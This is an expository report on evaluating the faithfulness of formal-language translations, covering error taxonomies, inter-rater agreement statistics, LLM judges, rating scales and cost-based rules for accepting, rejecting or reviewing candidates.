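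Many errors fit several categories, so each gets only one label, chosen by a priority order that puts specific categories before general ones such as "conclusion error". In one example, the source statement is that n is a prime power *if and only if* it can be written in a certain form, and the altered version keeps only the claim that *if* n is a prime power, it can be written in that form. An AI system first labeled this a conclusion error, and a second check changed the label to "logical connective misuse".

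To train and test their model, the researchers started with 17,825 translations they treated as faithful. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to introduce errors of chosen types, removed the results that didn't compile in Lean, and then had Claude Sonnet 4 check and relabel the rest. This left 52,521 labeled unfaithful translations.

Human experts reviewed a sample of the relabeling and judged it correct in 207 of 240 cases (86.2%). Where two experts reviewed the same case, they agreed on 36 of 38 (94.7%). The main text describes the 86.2% as the experts' accuracy, but according to the appendix it is the AI system's accuracy as judged by the experts. The experts gave a yes-or-no judgment on the system's output, so their agreement doesn't show that two experts would independently choose the same label from 28 categories.

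The table gives results on 7,030 test statements, of which 5,251 are unfaithful. F1 here combines precision and recall for reported errors. The last row gives the score of a hypothetical judge that calls every statement unfaithful.

| Judge | F1 for the verdict | F1 for the category |
|---|---|---|
| FormalRx-8B | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Always "unfaithful" | 0.86 | None |

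The verdict score of 0.88 is only slightly higher than a judge would get by rejecting every statement, because three quarters of the test statements are unfaithful. The model's precision and recall imply that it rejects about 18% of the faithful statements and accepts about 16% of the unfaithful ones.

Naming the error category is harder than giving the verdict, even for a model trained on the categories. FormalRx-8B named the right category, or correctly reported no error, for 64% of the statements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched FormalRx-8B on the verdict but did much worse on the category. Claude's lower category score doesn't show that it misunderstood the errors, because it had to apply 28 labels and an unfamiliar priority order with no training examples. It located the faulty code in 74% of cases, compared with 75% for FormalRx-8B.

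It is also unclear how well the categories work on errors that translators make by accident. ConsistencyCheck, a collection of such errors, has only faithful/unfaithful labels, so the categories could not be tested on it. FormalRx-8B's F1 on those labels was only 0.60, against 0.74 for GPT-5-mini. FormalRx-8B also reports only one error type per statement, although real translations often have several defects.

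### Typed feedback for repairs

The researchers also tested whether a detailed report helps an AI system correct its own translations. A translation model wrote eight Lean versions of each of 100 problems, and 42 problems had at least one version that a separate AI judge accepted. The model then revised versions that a checker had rejected. In one test, the checker was FormalRx, which supplied the error type, the location and a corrected statement. In the other, it was LeanScorer, and the model received only the verdict that the version was wrong. After three rounds, 49 problems had an accepted version with FormalRx and 44 with LeanScorer.

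The result favors detailed feedback, but it doesn't show that naming the error type helped. The corrected statement may account for most of the advantage, since the translation model could copy it. The two checkers also rejected different translations, so the model was revising different problems. A better test would return the same rejected translations to the model with only the error type, only the error's location or only the correction.

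### Error types and logical direction

Translation assessors agree on the broadest types of error. Huidrom and Belz (2023) reviewed schemes for errors of meaning in computer-generated text and found almost complete agreement on omission, addition and substitution as the top-level categories. Omission often makes a translation weaker than the original, and addition often makes it stronger.

NAATI's *Thai List of Error Categories* (2023), from Australia's certification body for translators, discusses a source sentence about soil carbon. The sentence says that the largest increases come in the first six to eight years after a change in land management, and that the rate of change drops to zero after 35 years. A translation that omits the second claim is weaker than the source.

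The match fails when the missing words limit a claim. For example, leaving out "in adults under fifty" makes the migraine summary's claim stronger than the trial's. Adding that limit would weaken the claim, just as adding a premise weakens a theorem.

Some schemes have categories that seem closer to strengthening and weakening. The translation company LILT lists over-translation and under-translation, which MQM defines as being more specific and less specific than the source. Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor (2025) include similar categories, "overspecification" and "overgeneralization", in their scheme for simplified texts. But more specific words don't always make a stronger claim. Replacing "dog" with "poodle" strengthens "she has a dog" but weakens "no dogs allowed".

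The categories in *FormalRx* have the same problem. The paper defines quantifier strengthening to include changing "the first n terms" to "all terms". That change strengthens "every one of the first ten terms is prime", but it weakens "at least one of the first ten terms is prime", because the prime could then be anywhere in the sequence. Other weakenings have labels that don't show whether the statement became stronger or weaker. Changing "if and only if" to "if" is a logical connective misuse, changing < to ≤ is a partial order error, and proving that one solution exists instead of infinitely many is a cardinality error.

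The sorting candidates show how error types can group opposite mistakes together:

| Candidate | MQM type | FormalRx category | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted-only | Omission | Conclusion error | Weaker |
| Stable | Addition | Conclusion error | Stronger |
| No-duplicates | Addition | Redundant premise | Weaker |

MQM gives the same type to the stable and no-duplicates candidates, and FormalRx gives the same category to the stable and sorted-only ones. In each pair, one candidate is safe to enforce and the other isn't. The types therefore can't replace a statement of the direction, but they are still useful for repair, because a programmer who sees "redundant premise" knows what to delete.

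Assessors also tolerate some differences in logical strength. In another example from its graders' training, ATA accepts "people should be treated fairly" as an idiomatic way to express the same expectation as a German phrase meaning that people should not face discrimination. Fair treatment arguably requires more than an absence of discrimination, since an employer can underpay everyone equally. In a contract or a formal policy, this translation could seriously strengthen the requirement.

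Hidden assumptions fit the translation categories least well. If the candidate states the assumption, as the no-duplicates specification does, an assessor can mark it as an addition. But a translation may also need to state something the source leaves unsaid, like the "n ≥ 2" in the Lean version of the prime-factor statement. A translator working into Hungarian may also drop an explanation that Hungarians put the family name first, because the readers already know it. An assessor who compared only the words would mark the first as an addition and the second as an omission, though neither changes what the reader should understand. Under NAATI's category of "unjustified insertion", only additions made without good reason count as errors.

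When only the judge makes an assumption, the translation contains no words to mark for it. ATA's grading standards cover some of these cases. If the source is open to interpretation, graders must give the candidate the benefit of the doubt whenever reasonably possible. This is fair to someone taking an exam, but the user of a formal specification would learn only that it passed, not which reading of the source it passed under.

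A more useful report would record the error type, the direction, the assumption and the severity separately. For the no-duplicates candidate, it could read: "The candidate adds the premise that no two prices are equal. This weakens the specification. The error is critical for sorting orders by price but harmless for sorting customers by customer number."

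## Agreement between judges on coarse and fine scales

A finer scale gives two judges more ways to disagree. They will usually agree more often on "pass or fail" than on a score from 0 to 100, but with only two options they will also agree more often by chance. Several statistics correct for chance agreement, and they differ in what they count as a disagreement.

### Agreement beyond chance

Jacob Cohen introduced *kappa* in 1960 for two judges who sort the same items into categories. Let pₒ be the share of items on which they agree. Let pₑ be the share on which they would agree if each judge used the categories as often as before but assigned them at random. Then

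κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. All disagreements count equally, however close the two categories are.

Suppose two judges check 100 specifications:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 90 | 4 |
| **A fails** | 4 | 2 |

Two judges who each pass 94 of 100 translations and give the same verdict on 92 have a raw agreement of 92%. Chance alone would produce agreement of pₑ = 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29. If they had instead both passed 46, both failed 46 and disagreed on the same 8, raw agreement would still be 92%, but kappa would be 0.84.

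This is the *prevalence problem*, in which kappa falls when nearly all items belong to one category, even if raw agreement stays the same. The low figure is informative for someone worried about false acceptances, though some people see it as a defect of kappa because the judges agree on almost everything. When one judge fails a specification, the other also fails it in only 2 of 6 cases. The 92% agreement comes almost entirely from specifications both judges passed. The full table shows this better than either kappa or raw agreement.

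The same caution applies to the agreement between two experts on 36 of 38 FormalRx labels. If each expert approved about 86% of the labels, the rate in the larger sample, they would agree on about 29 of the 38 by chance.

### Near misses and opposite verdicts

On a scale with several levels, "faithful" against "partly faithful" seems a smaller disagreement than "faithful" against "unfaithful". *Weighted kappa* takes this into account:

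κw = 1 − (sum of wᵢⱼoᵢⱼ) / (sum of wᵢⱼeᵢⱼ)

Here oᵢⱼ is the share of items that judge A puts in level i and judge B in level j, eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of that disagreement. Agreement has weight 0. Linear weights equal how many levels apart the two judgments are, and quadratic weights equal the square of that distance. If all disagreements have weight 1, the formula gives ordinary kappa.

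Here are two judges who rate 100 translations on three levels:

| | B: unfaithful | B: partly | B: faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: unfaithful** | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| **A: partly** | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| **A: faithful** | 0 | 10 | 20 |

All 40 disagreements between the two judges are one level apart. Another pair of judges could use each level just as often and also agree on 60 translations, but give opposite verdicts on the other 40, with one saying "faithful" and the other "unfaithful".

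| Statistic | One level apart | Opposite verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 60% | 60% |
| Kappa | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.67 | −0.33 |

Ordinary kappa can't distinguish the two pairs. Weighted kappa can, but its value depends on the weights chosen, as a severity score's does.

The number of levels also affects agreement. If the judges count both "unfaithful" and "partly" as a fail, raw agreement for the pair one level apart rises from 60% to 80% and kappa from 0.39 to 0.52, although neither judge has changed any opinion. For the pair with opposite verdicts, raw agreement stays at 60% and kappa falls to 0.05. A kappa of 0.5 on pass/fail verdicts therefore can't be compared directly with a kappa of 0.5 on a six-level scale. A fair comparison should have the same judges rate the same items on both scales, then test how well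 each set of ratings predicts some outside result, such as whether a repair turned out to be necessary.

### Several judges and numerical scores

Krippendorff's *alpha* works for any number of judges, even if some of them skip items:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the data. The user chooses the measure of disagreement, which is 0 or 1 for unordered categories and usually the squared difference for numerical scores. For the 100 specifications, alpha is 0.29, the same as kappa. The two can differ when one judge is stricter than the other, because kappa calculates chance agreement from how often each judge gives each rating, while alpha pools all the ratings.

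The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is common for numerical scores. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, use a version that treats each score as an overall mean plus an effect of the item, an effect of the judge and a leftover error. With n items and k judges, the reliability of one judge's scores is

ICC = (MSI − MSE) / (MSI + (k − 1)MSE + (k/n)(MSR − MSE))

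MSI measures how much the items' average scores vary, MSR how much the judges' averages vary, and MSE how much variation is left over. The ICC is high if most of the variation comes from real differences between items.

For example, one judge gives three translations 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5. The ordinary correlation is 1, because both judges rank the translations in the same order with the same spacing. But MSI is 2, MSR is 6 and MSE is 0, so the ICC is 2 / (2 + 4) = 0.33. If 3 is the pass mark, the first judge passes one translation and the second passes all three, a difference the correlation doesn't show.

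The ICC has its own version of the prevalence problem, because it falls when the items are similar in quality. In the study by Li, Zhao and colleagues, the average scores of people and language models differed by 10% of the scale on both a summary benchmark and a sentence-similarity benchmark, but the ICC was 0.58 for the summaries and 0.91 for the sentence pairs. Judges whose scores are close can therefore have a low ICC if most candidates are nearly right.

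### Cutting a scale in two

Researchers often collect scores and then turn them into pass/fail labels. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002), in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, argue that this is rarely justified. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution and that a share p of them lies above the cut. Cutting the scores multiplies their correlation with any other normally distributed measure by

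h / √(p(1 − p))

where h is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut. For a cut at the median, h is 0.399 and p is 0.5, so the factor is 0.80. If a faithfulness score correlates at 0.6 with the minutes an expert needs for repairs, the pass/fail label will correlate at only 0.48. To detect a weak correlation just as reliably, a study would need about 57% more items.

A pass/fail cut loses information because it gives a candidate just above the cut the same label as a perfect one, and gives opposite labels to two nearly identical candidates on either side of it. It loses more when it divides the candidates unevenly. If 90% of candidates pass, the factor is about 0.58.

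This argument applies only if the underlying quantity is graded. Repair time is graded, but whether every program that meets the candidate also meets the source has a yes-or-no answer, so a pass/fail label for it loses no information. The calculation also applies only to labels made from scores, and a judge who is asked directly whether a candidate is faithful may look for a single disqualifying error and never form a score.

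### The number of points

Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal Number of Response Categories in Rating Scales*, had 149 people rate a shop or restaurant they had recently visited, on scales with 2 to 11 points and on one with 101 points. Scales with two, three or four points did relatively poorly on several measures of reliability, validity and ability to tell respondents apart. Results improved as the number of points increased to about seven. With more than ten points, people's answers tended to be less consistent when they repeated the ratings. Respondents liked the ten-point scale best, closely followed by the seven-point and nine-point scales.

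This is evidence against very short scales for opinions about service, but it applies only partly to faithfulness. Customers can't be wrong about how much they liked a restaurant, whereas a judge can overlook a dropped premise and will then give the wrong answer on any scale. More points help if judges can perceive finer differences and the levels have clear meanings.

### Comparisons on faithfulness itself

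Judges can also compare candidates instead of rating them. In *best-worst scaling*, a judge sees several items and picks the best and the worst. With four items, these two choices settle five of the six pairs. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) tested the method by having people judge how positive or negative words and phrases sound. Best-worst scaling with three judgments per term was as reliable as a rating scale with ten ratings per term.

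*Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Tang, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) compared a rating scale with best-worst scaling for judging faithfulness. Crowd workers used both formats to judge summaries from two news datasets. Best-worst scaling was more reliable across the datasets, while the reliability of the rating scale depended heavily on the dataset and task design.

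If a judge using best-worst scaling picks the exact sorting candidate as best and the sorted-only one as worst, only the order of the other two remains unknown. But the comparison can't show that the winner is faithful. If the exact candidate were missing, the judge would still have to pick a winner, although all three remaining candidates fail the requirement. Best-worst scaling is therefore useful for ranking translation systems or choosing a draft, but a user who needs to accept or reject one translation has to ask whether it meets the requirement.

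Another option is to keep the judgment binary but apply it to smaller pieces of text. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared this with rating a whole summary, using 120 summaries of science-fiction stories (from the SQuALITY dataset) and of biomedical papers (from PubMed). Three annotators judged each piece, usually a clause, as faithful or not, and the summary's score was the share of faithful pieces. The table shows how far the annotators' scores for one summary typically differed, as a standard deviation on a 100-point scale.

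| Summaries | Whole-text rating | Average of clause labels |
|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The largest improvement, on SQuALITY, is also the least certain, because Krishna and colleagues took the whole-text ratings from an earlier study that used other annotators and a scale from 1 to 100. For PubMed, they collected both kinds of judgment themselves, with a five-point scale for whole texts, and the improvement was smaller. It was smallest for the summaries that copied less, which are harder to check against the source.

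Averaging can also hide disagreement. Suppose a summary has 20 clauses. One annotator rejects the first two, and another rejects the last two. Both give the summary a score of 90, but they don't agree on a single error, and kappa for their clause labels is −0.11. A smaller spread in scores makes the average more dependable for comparing systems, but it doesn't show that annotators would find the same mistakes.

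Both methods ranked the systems in the same order. Clause labels gave more precise estimates from the same number of summaries and show where a problem is, but they take more work. With labels for only a random half of the clauses, the ranking of summaries stayed close to the ranking based on all clauses (rank correlation 0.89), although individual scores varied more between annotators.

Finer scores can also help in evaluating automatic judges. In *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, Zhong and Litman tested such judges on four datasets of long documents and found that fine-grained continuous scores were more reliable than binary classification for comparing the judges.

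### Borderline sentences

Judges can disagree because one of them made a mistake, or because the task doesn't determine a single right answer. Researchers studying summaries have recently tried to separate these causes.

Judges sometimes apply different criteria under the same name. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) examines answers that add correct facts missing from the reference text. Such an answer can count as a "hallucination" if the criterion is faithfulness to the source, but not if it is factual correctness. When factual correctness was the intended criterion, automatic labels wrongly flagged 52.9% of the correct answers. After the researchers removed the added details, the share fell to 23.2%. More annotators would not have fixed this, because the error lay in the definition and always went in the same direction.

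A judgment may also depend on outside knowledge or on how a reader interprets an ambiguous word. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) reviews labels from FaithBench, a collection of summaries. One source document about a Booker Prize shortlist says that this is the prize's 46th year, while the summary calls it the 2014 prize. All of FaithBench's annotators had marked the summary sentence as consistent. The paper labels it "out-dependent" because a reader needs outside knowledge to connect the 46th year with 2014. Another document reports that a jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace". The annotators had unanimously marked the summary sentence as a clear error, but the paper calls it ambiguous because the verdict depends on what "its" refers to. Any agreement statistic would count both unanimous labels as successes, even though the annotators may all have made the same unstated assumption.

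An "ambiguous" label is useful only if people can agree on when to apply it. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) reports encouraging evidence from meeting summaries. Professional linguists decided whether each summary sentence had an ambiguity that affected its evaluation and, if so, categorized and described it. Kappa for the yes-or-no question was about 0.73. This was calculated on the final dataset, after two experts had reviewed the responses and made the final decisions, so linguists working alone might agree less. Requiring a description of the ambiguity would also suit FaithAlign's "undecidable" label.

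Long texts are also difficult to judge because the judge has to turn an impression of many sentences into one verdict. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compares labels for whole summaries with labels for their sentences and concludes that the whole-summary labels are not "locally faithful". A summary with nine good sentences and one bad one fails if the worst sentence decides the verdict, but may pass if the annotator goes by the general impression. Only summaries that mix faithful and unfaithful sentences can show which rule an annotator follows. People and models don't always agree on which summaries are mixed. In one group of 25 summaries, people found 4% to be mixed and the LLM judges found 47%. In another group, people found 28% and the models found 14%, because the models missed subtle errors.

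### LLM judges on different scales

LLM judges often score the same text differently on repeated runs, as Haldar and Hockenmaier also found in *Rating Roulette* (2025). A longer scale doesn't remove the problem, but it changes the kind of error. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* had twelve judges score pairs of chat responses, one response at a time, and checked whether the response that GPT-4 preferred got the higher score. For one of them, Llama 70B, the results were:

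| Scale | Preferred response higher | Tie | Preferred response lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |

The ten-point scale broke many ties, mostly in the right direction, but the share of separated pairs in the right order fell from 87% to 84%. All twelve judges had more correct orderings and more reversed ones on the longer scale. Correct orderings increased more for seven judges, including Llama 70B, while reversed ones increased more for the other five. For those five, the extra points separated tied responses without helping to show which was better. GPT-4's preferences are only a stand-in for quality.

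Li, Zhao and colleagues directly tested how the range of the scale affects agreement. Twelve graduate students and six LLMs scored the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The items came from six benchmarks, including tests of toxicity, moral choices and truthfulness. The main comparison is between the students' average score and the models' average score, and the table shows the ICC between the two.

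| Scale | All 150 items | Summaries | Sentence similarity | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.582 | 0.905 | 0.517 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.463 | 0.878 | 0.570 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.567 | 0.928 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall, but it beat 0–100 only slightly. Each of the last three columns covers just 25 items, and each has a different best or worst scale, so the evidence for a general rule is weak. The choice of judge mattered more than the scale. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-4o had an ICC of 0.816 with the average human score, while the small model Mistral 7B had 0.596.

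The results also don't show how many levels a scale should have, because raters could use fractions on all three scales. A score of 3.7 out of 5 is as fine-grained as 74 out of 100. The experiment varied only the range of the numbers and included no pass/fail condition, so it doesn't show whether graded judgments are better or worse than pass/fail ones.

The panel of models agreed much less on summaries, the benchmark closest to judging translations, than on all items together. On the 0–5 scale, its ICC was 0.944 over all items but only 0.573 for summaries. The human panel's ICC for summaries was 0.930, so the students could judge them consistently. Before relying on an LLM judge, a team should therefore measure agreement on its own kind of material, because high average agreement over unrelated tasks is weak evidence of agreement on formal specifications.

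### More than one reasonable answer

When people check an LLM judge against human labels, they usually ask each rater for one answer per item. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study what happens when a rater finds several answers reasonable but can give only one. They call this *rating indeterminacy*.

Suppose that 70 of 100 translations are clearly faithful, 10 are clearly unfaithful, and 20 could reasonably get either label. Human raters who have to choose mark all 20 as unfaithful, to be cautious. Two LLM judges then take the same test:

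- Judge A gets all 80 clear cases right and calls the 20 borderline ones faithful. It matches the human labels on 80%.
- Judge B gets 10 of the clear cases wrong and calls the borderline ones unfaithful. It matches the human labels on 90%.

Judge B looks better, but if the raters had marked every answer they considered reasonable, all of judge A's verdicts would have been acceptable, compared with 90 of judge B's. Because the raters marked only one answer per item, the test partly measures whether a judge breaks ties the same way they do.

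In Guerdan and colleagues' experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial LLMs, judges chosen by the standard method performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using the full set of acceptable answers, though the typical gap was smaller. The 31% figure also depends on assumptions about how often people would have accepted more than one answer. The existing data recorded only one answer per person for each item, so the researchers had to test different rates.

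A longer scale does not solve this problem, because raters may choose 5 out of 10 for different reasons. One rater may accept both "faithful" and "unfaithful" and have no better way to record that, while another may be sure that the translation is half wrong. If a project can say in advance how to treat borderline cases, raters need to give only one answer. A company checking refund policies could tell its raters to fail any policy that allows an unauthorized refund under some plausible reading. Otherwise, raters should be able to select both answers.

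### Errors in expert labels

High agreement with experts is little evidence of accuracy if the experts are wrong. *ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) built ConsistencyCheck from 859 human-written Lean statements in two widely used benchmarks, miniF2F and ProofNet. Two annotators independently compared each statement with the original problem, and a senior expert settled disagreements. They found errors of meaning in 16.4% of the miniF2F statements and 38.5% of the ProofNet ones. Researchers had been using these statements to test theorem provers and, in some cases, as references for judging translations.

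In one ProofNet exercise, a complex number solves a certain equation with constant term √11. The task is to prove that the number is algebraic of degree at most 80, meaning that it also solves an equation with rational coefficients and degree at most 80. The annotators listed two errors in the Lean version, which replaces √11 with 11 and "at most 80" with "less than 80". They didn't mention that it also declares the number to be real instead of complex. The verdict of unfaithful is right either way, but someone who fixed only the two listed errors would still have an unfaithful statement.

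Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the seven LLM judges that Chen and colleagues tested, agreed with the expert labels on 85.8% of the statements. Given the error rates above, a judge that accepted every statement would have been right about 74% of the time.

The labels later came under review. *FYAN* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used 300 of the statements, half with each label, to compare two judges that run on the same language model. The *direct judge* reads the problem and the Lean statement and gives a verdict. The *audit* splits both into objects, hypotheses and claims, has the model match those of the problem with those of the Lean statement, and uses ordinary code to grade each match from 0 to 3. A statement passes if its lowest grade is at least 2.

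The researchers then relabeled all 300 statements. Claude Opus 5.5 screened them without seeing the original labels or either judge's verdict, and the researchers confirmed every result. Of the 150 statements originally labeled faithful, 56 became unfaithful, and none changed from unfaithful to faithful. The table compares each judge's verdicts with both sets of labels. Kappa is calculated from the published counts.

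| Measure | Direct, original labels | Audit, original labels | Direct, new labels | Audit, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.3% | 80.7% | 75.0% | 81.3% |
| Kappa | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfaithful statements caught | 82.0% | 87.3% | 63.6% | 77.7% |
| Rejections that were correct | 93.9% | 77.1% | 100% | 94.1% |

The new labels reverse the order of the judges on accuracy and kappa, but not in the last two rows. Under both sets of labels, the audit catches more unfaithful statements, and the direct judge's rejections are more often correct.

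Only some of the 56 changes correct an obvious mistake. Zhao and colleagues divide them into three groups:

- 8 statements are not equivalent to the problem. In one, the premises contradict each other, so the theorem is vacuously true.
- 36 are equivalent to the problem, but only by an argument that a reader wouldn't see at a glance.
- 12 depend on a reading or an assumption that the problem doesn't state.

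If only the eight labels in the first group had changed, the direct judge would still have been more accurate than the audit. Those eight labels out of 300 can move accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points, which would leave the direct judge with at least 85.6% and the audit with at most 83.4%. So the reversal depends on the other 48 statements, which the researchers relabeled as unfaithful under a stricter criterion. They designed the audit to enforce that criterion, which gives it an advantage under the new labels.

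The stricter criterion isn't always better. One exercise asks for a proof that every normal operator on a complex inner-product space has a square root. The Lean statement adds the assumption that the space is finite-dimensional. The textbook assumes this throughout, so the original annotators accepted the addition. Zhao and colleagues count the statement as unfaithful because the exercise doesn't mention finite dimension. As with the exercise on real and complex vector spaces, the right verdict depends on whether the judge has the rest of the book.

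Such choices arose for 51 of the 300 statements in the audit, which received a grade of 1. This grade means that the Lean statement differs from the problem in substance, but a further proof might bridge the difference. The original annotators had passed 18 of these statements and failed 33, so neither a pass mark of 1 nor a pass mark of 2 reproduces their verdicts.

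## Turning judgments into decisions to accept, reject or review

A pass mark of 1 risks a different error from a pass mark of 2. The better choice depends on how much harm each error does and how often the translator gets things wrong.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a candidate is unfaithful, given everything the judge has reported. Let A be the cost of a false acceptance and R the cost of a false rejection, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Accepting the candidate then has an expected cost of pA, and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)R. Accepting is cheaper when pA < (1 − p)R, which rearranges to

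p < R / (A + R)

Suppose the shop would pay $900 to clean up after accepting a bad sorting specification and $100 for a programmer to replace a good one that it had rejected. The threshold is 100/(900 + 100), so the shop should accept any specification with less than a 10% chance of being unfaithful. If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%. If a false acceptance costs 99 times as much as a false rejection, the threshold is 1%.

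The loss A also depends on the kind of error. A team that only enforces the specification loses little by accepting a strengthening, so a judgment that gives the direction of the error lets the team be more lenient with strengthenings than with other errors.

The probability p is not the judge's error rate. Let e be the share of all candidates that are unfaithful, m the share of unfaithful candidates that the judge accepts, and f the share of faithful candidates that it rejects. The probability that a rejected candidate really is unfaithful is

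e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

*Beyond Compilation* works this out for a judge with f and m both at 10%. If 30% of a translator's output is unfaithful, 79% of the judge's rejections are correct, but this falls to 8% if only 1% of the output is unfaithful. At 1%, the judge rejects 9 of the 10 unfaithful candidates in every 1,000, along with 99 of the 990 faithful ones.

A candidate from the better translator that the judge rejects therefore has an 8% chance of being unfaithful, which is below the shop's 10% threshold. If the shop can only accept or reject, it should accept everything this translator produces and ignore the judge.

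### When a human review pays

A third option is to pay a person to check the candidate. Let H be the cost of a review, and suppose for now that the reviewer is always right. Review is cheaper than accepting when H < pA and cheaper than rejecting when H < (1 − p)R, so it pays when

H/A < p < 1 − H/R

This band exists only if H is less than AR/(A + R), which is $90 for the shop. If a review costs $45, the shop should send a candidate to a person when p is between 5% and 55%, but if it costs $95, the shop should never do so. The table shows what four policies would cost the shop for 1,000 candidates, with a judge that makes each type of error 10% of the time and reviews that cost $45 each.

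| Policy | 30% unfaithful | 1% unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | $270,000 | $9,000 |
| Follow the judge | $34,000 | $10,800 |
| Accept what the judge accepts and review the rest | $42,300 | $5,760 |
| Review everything | $45,000 | $45,000 |

Following the judge is cheapest with the weaker translator, because most of the judge's rejections are correct and reviewing them wastes money. With the better translator, following the judge costs more than having no judge, but the judge is still useful for choosing which 108 candidates a person should read.

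Real reviewers make mistakes. The expected cost of those mistakes adds to H and narrows the band.

The rule also needs p, the probability that a candidate is unfaithful. To estimate it, a team has to count how many past candidates with similar faithfulness scores were unfaithful, because a score of 0.85 doesn't mean a 15% chance of being unfaithful. The count relies on expert labels, which may be wrong, and the team has to repeat it whenever it changes translators. The Equivalence Spectrum's review band, from 0.78 to 0.93, comes from such a comparison with expert labels but doesn't account for any user's costs, so a particular user may need different limits.

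### Amazon's seven outcomes

A judge can also report why it can't decide, which helps a user choose between review, clarification and repair. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks do this for chatbot answers. A company uploads a document such as an HR handbook, and the system translates it into logical rules. When somebody asks the chatbot a question, LLMs translate the question and the answer into the same logical terms, and a solver compares them with the rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* lists seven outcomes:

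| Outcome | Meaning | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules prove the answer | Send it and keep the proof for audits |
| Invalid | The answer contradicts the rules | Rewrite or block it |
| Satisfiable | The answer is true under some conditions and false under others | Add the missing conditions, ask the user, or send it with a caveat |
| Impossible | The input contradicts itself, or the rules conflict | Check the input, then the rules |
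| Translation ambiguous | The LLMs translated the text in different ways | Ask the user, or describe the rules' terms better |
| Too complex | The text or rules exceed what the system can process | Shorten or simplify them |
| No translation | Some of the text has no counterpart in the rules | Add the missing concepts if they matter |

One of AWS's example rules is that a full-time employee with more than 12 months of service is eligible for parental leave. If an employee mentions 18 months of service but not whether the job is full-time, the answer "yes, you are eligible" is satisfiable. This result reveals that the answer assumes the job is full-time.

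The same answer to a part-time employee is also satisfiable, because the rule doesn't exclude anyone. If the handbook says that *only* full-time employees are eligible, the formal rule is weaker than the handbook's, and the solver can't detect that the answer is wrong. The checks therefore depend on an earlier judgment of the rules. AWS supports this judgment with a report that gives two scores from 0 to 1. The coverage score measures how much of the document the rules represent, and the accuracy score measures how closely they match it. The report also links each rule to the sentences that support it.

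Ambiguity has its own threshold. Several LLMs translate the text independently, and the confidence score is the share of them whose translations are logically equivalent. If the score is below the threshold the company has chosen, the system returns "translation ambiguous", with up to two competing translations and up to two scenarios in which they differ. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 produces more ambiguous results but fewer wrong verdicts.

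Agreement between the LLMs doesn't guarantee a correct translation. In another of AWS's examples, a rule counts service in months and an employee mentions 2 years. If every LLM entered 2 instead of 24, the confidence score would be 1.0.

According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the checks return findings but don't block anything, and the application decides what to do. When an answer contains several claims, the overall result is the worst result for any claim, and AWS ranks "translation ambiguous" as worse than "invalid". An application that reads only the overall result could therefore ask for clarification when one of the claims is false. Even a valid result covers only what the rules can express. For example, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's ..." could be judged valid if no rule mentions fake notes.

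*FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a checker for translations of English sentences into logic. The checker derives possible readings of the sentence and certifies a translation that is equivalent to at least one of them. It reports "not derivable" if it finds no match after searching every reading it supports, and it abstains if the check is inconclusive. A fourth outcome is for translations that break the rules of the formal language. For an ambiguous sentence, this checker would certify a translation of either reading, while Amazon's would report the ambiguity if enough of its LLMs disagreed. Certification is suitable when any reasonable reading is acceptable, but a user who meant a particular reading still has to check which one the translation expresses.

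### Two judges and a minimum grade of 9

*Beyond Compilation* tests a strict rule for accepting Lean translations. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each grade a translation from 0 to 10, and the rule accepts it if it compiles and both grades are at least 9. The grading instructions allow only a tiny mismatch for a 9. A 7 or 8 means the statement mostly matches but has a noticeable difference, such as an important strengthening or weakening.

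The researchers ran an AI agent on 227 textbook statements. The agent could look up definitions, request a draft from a specialized translator, and revise its work using Lean's error messages. Lean compiled 87.2% of the agent's translations, but the rule accepted only 57.7%.

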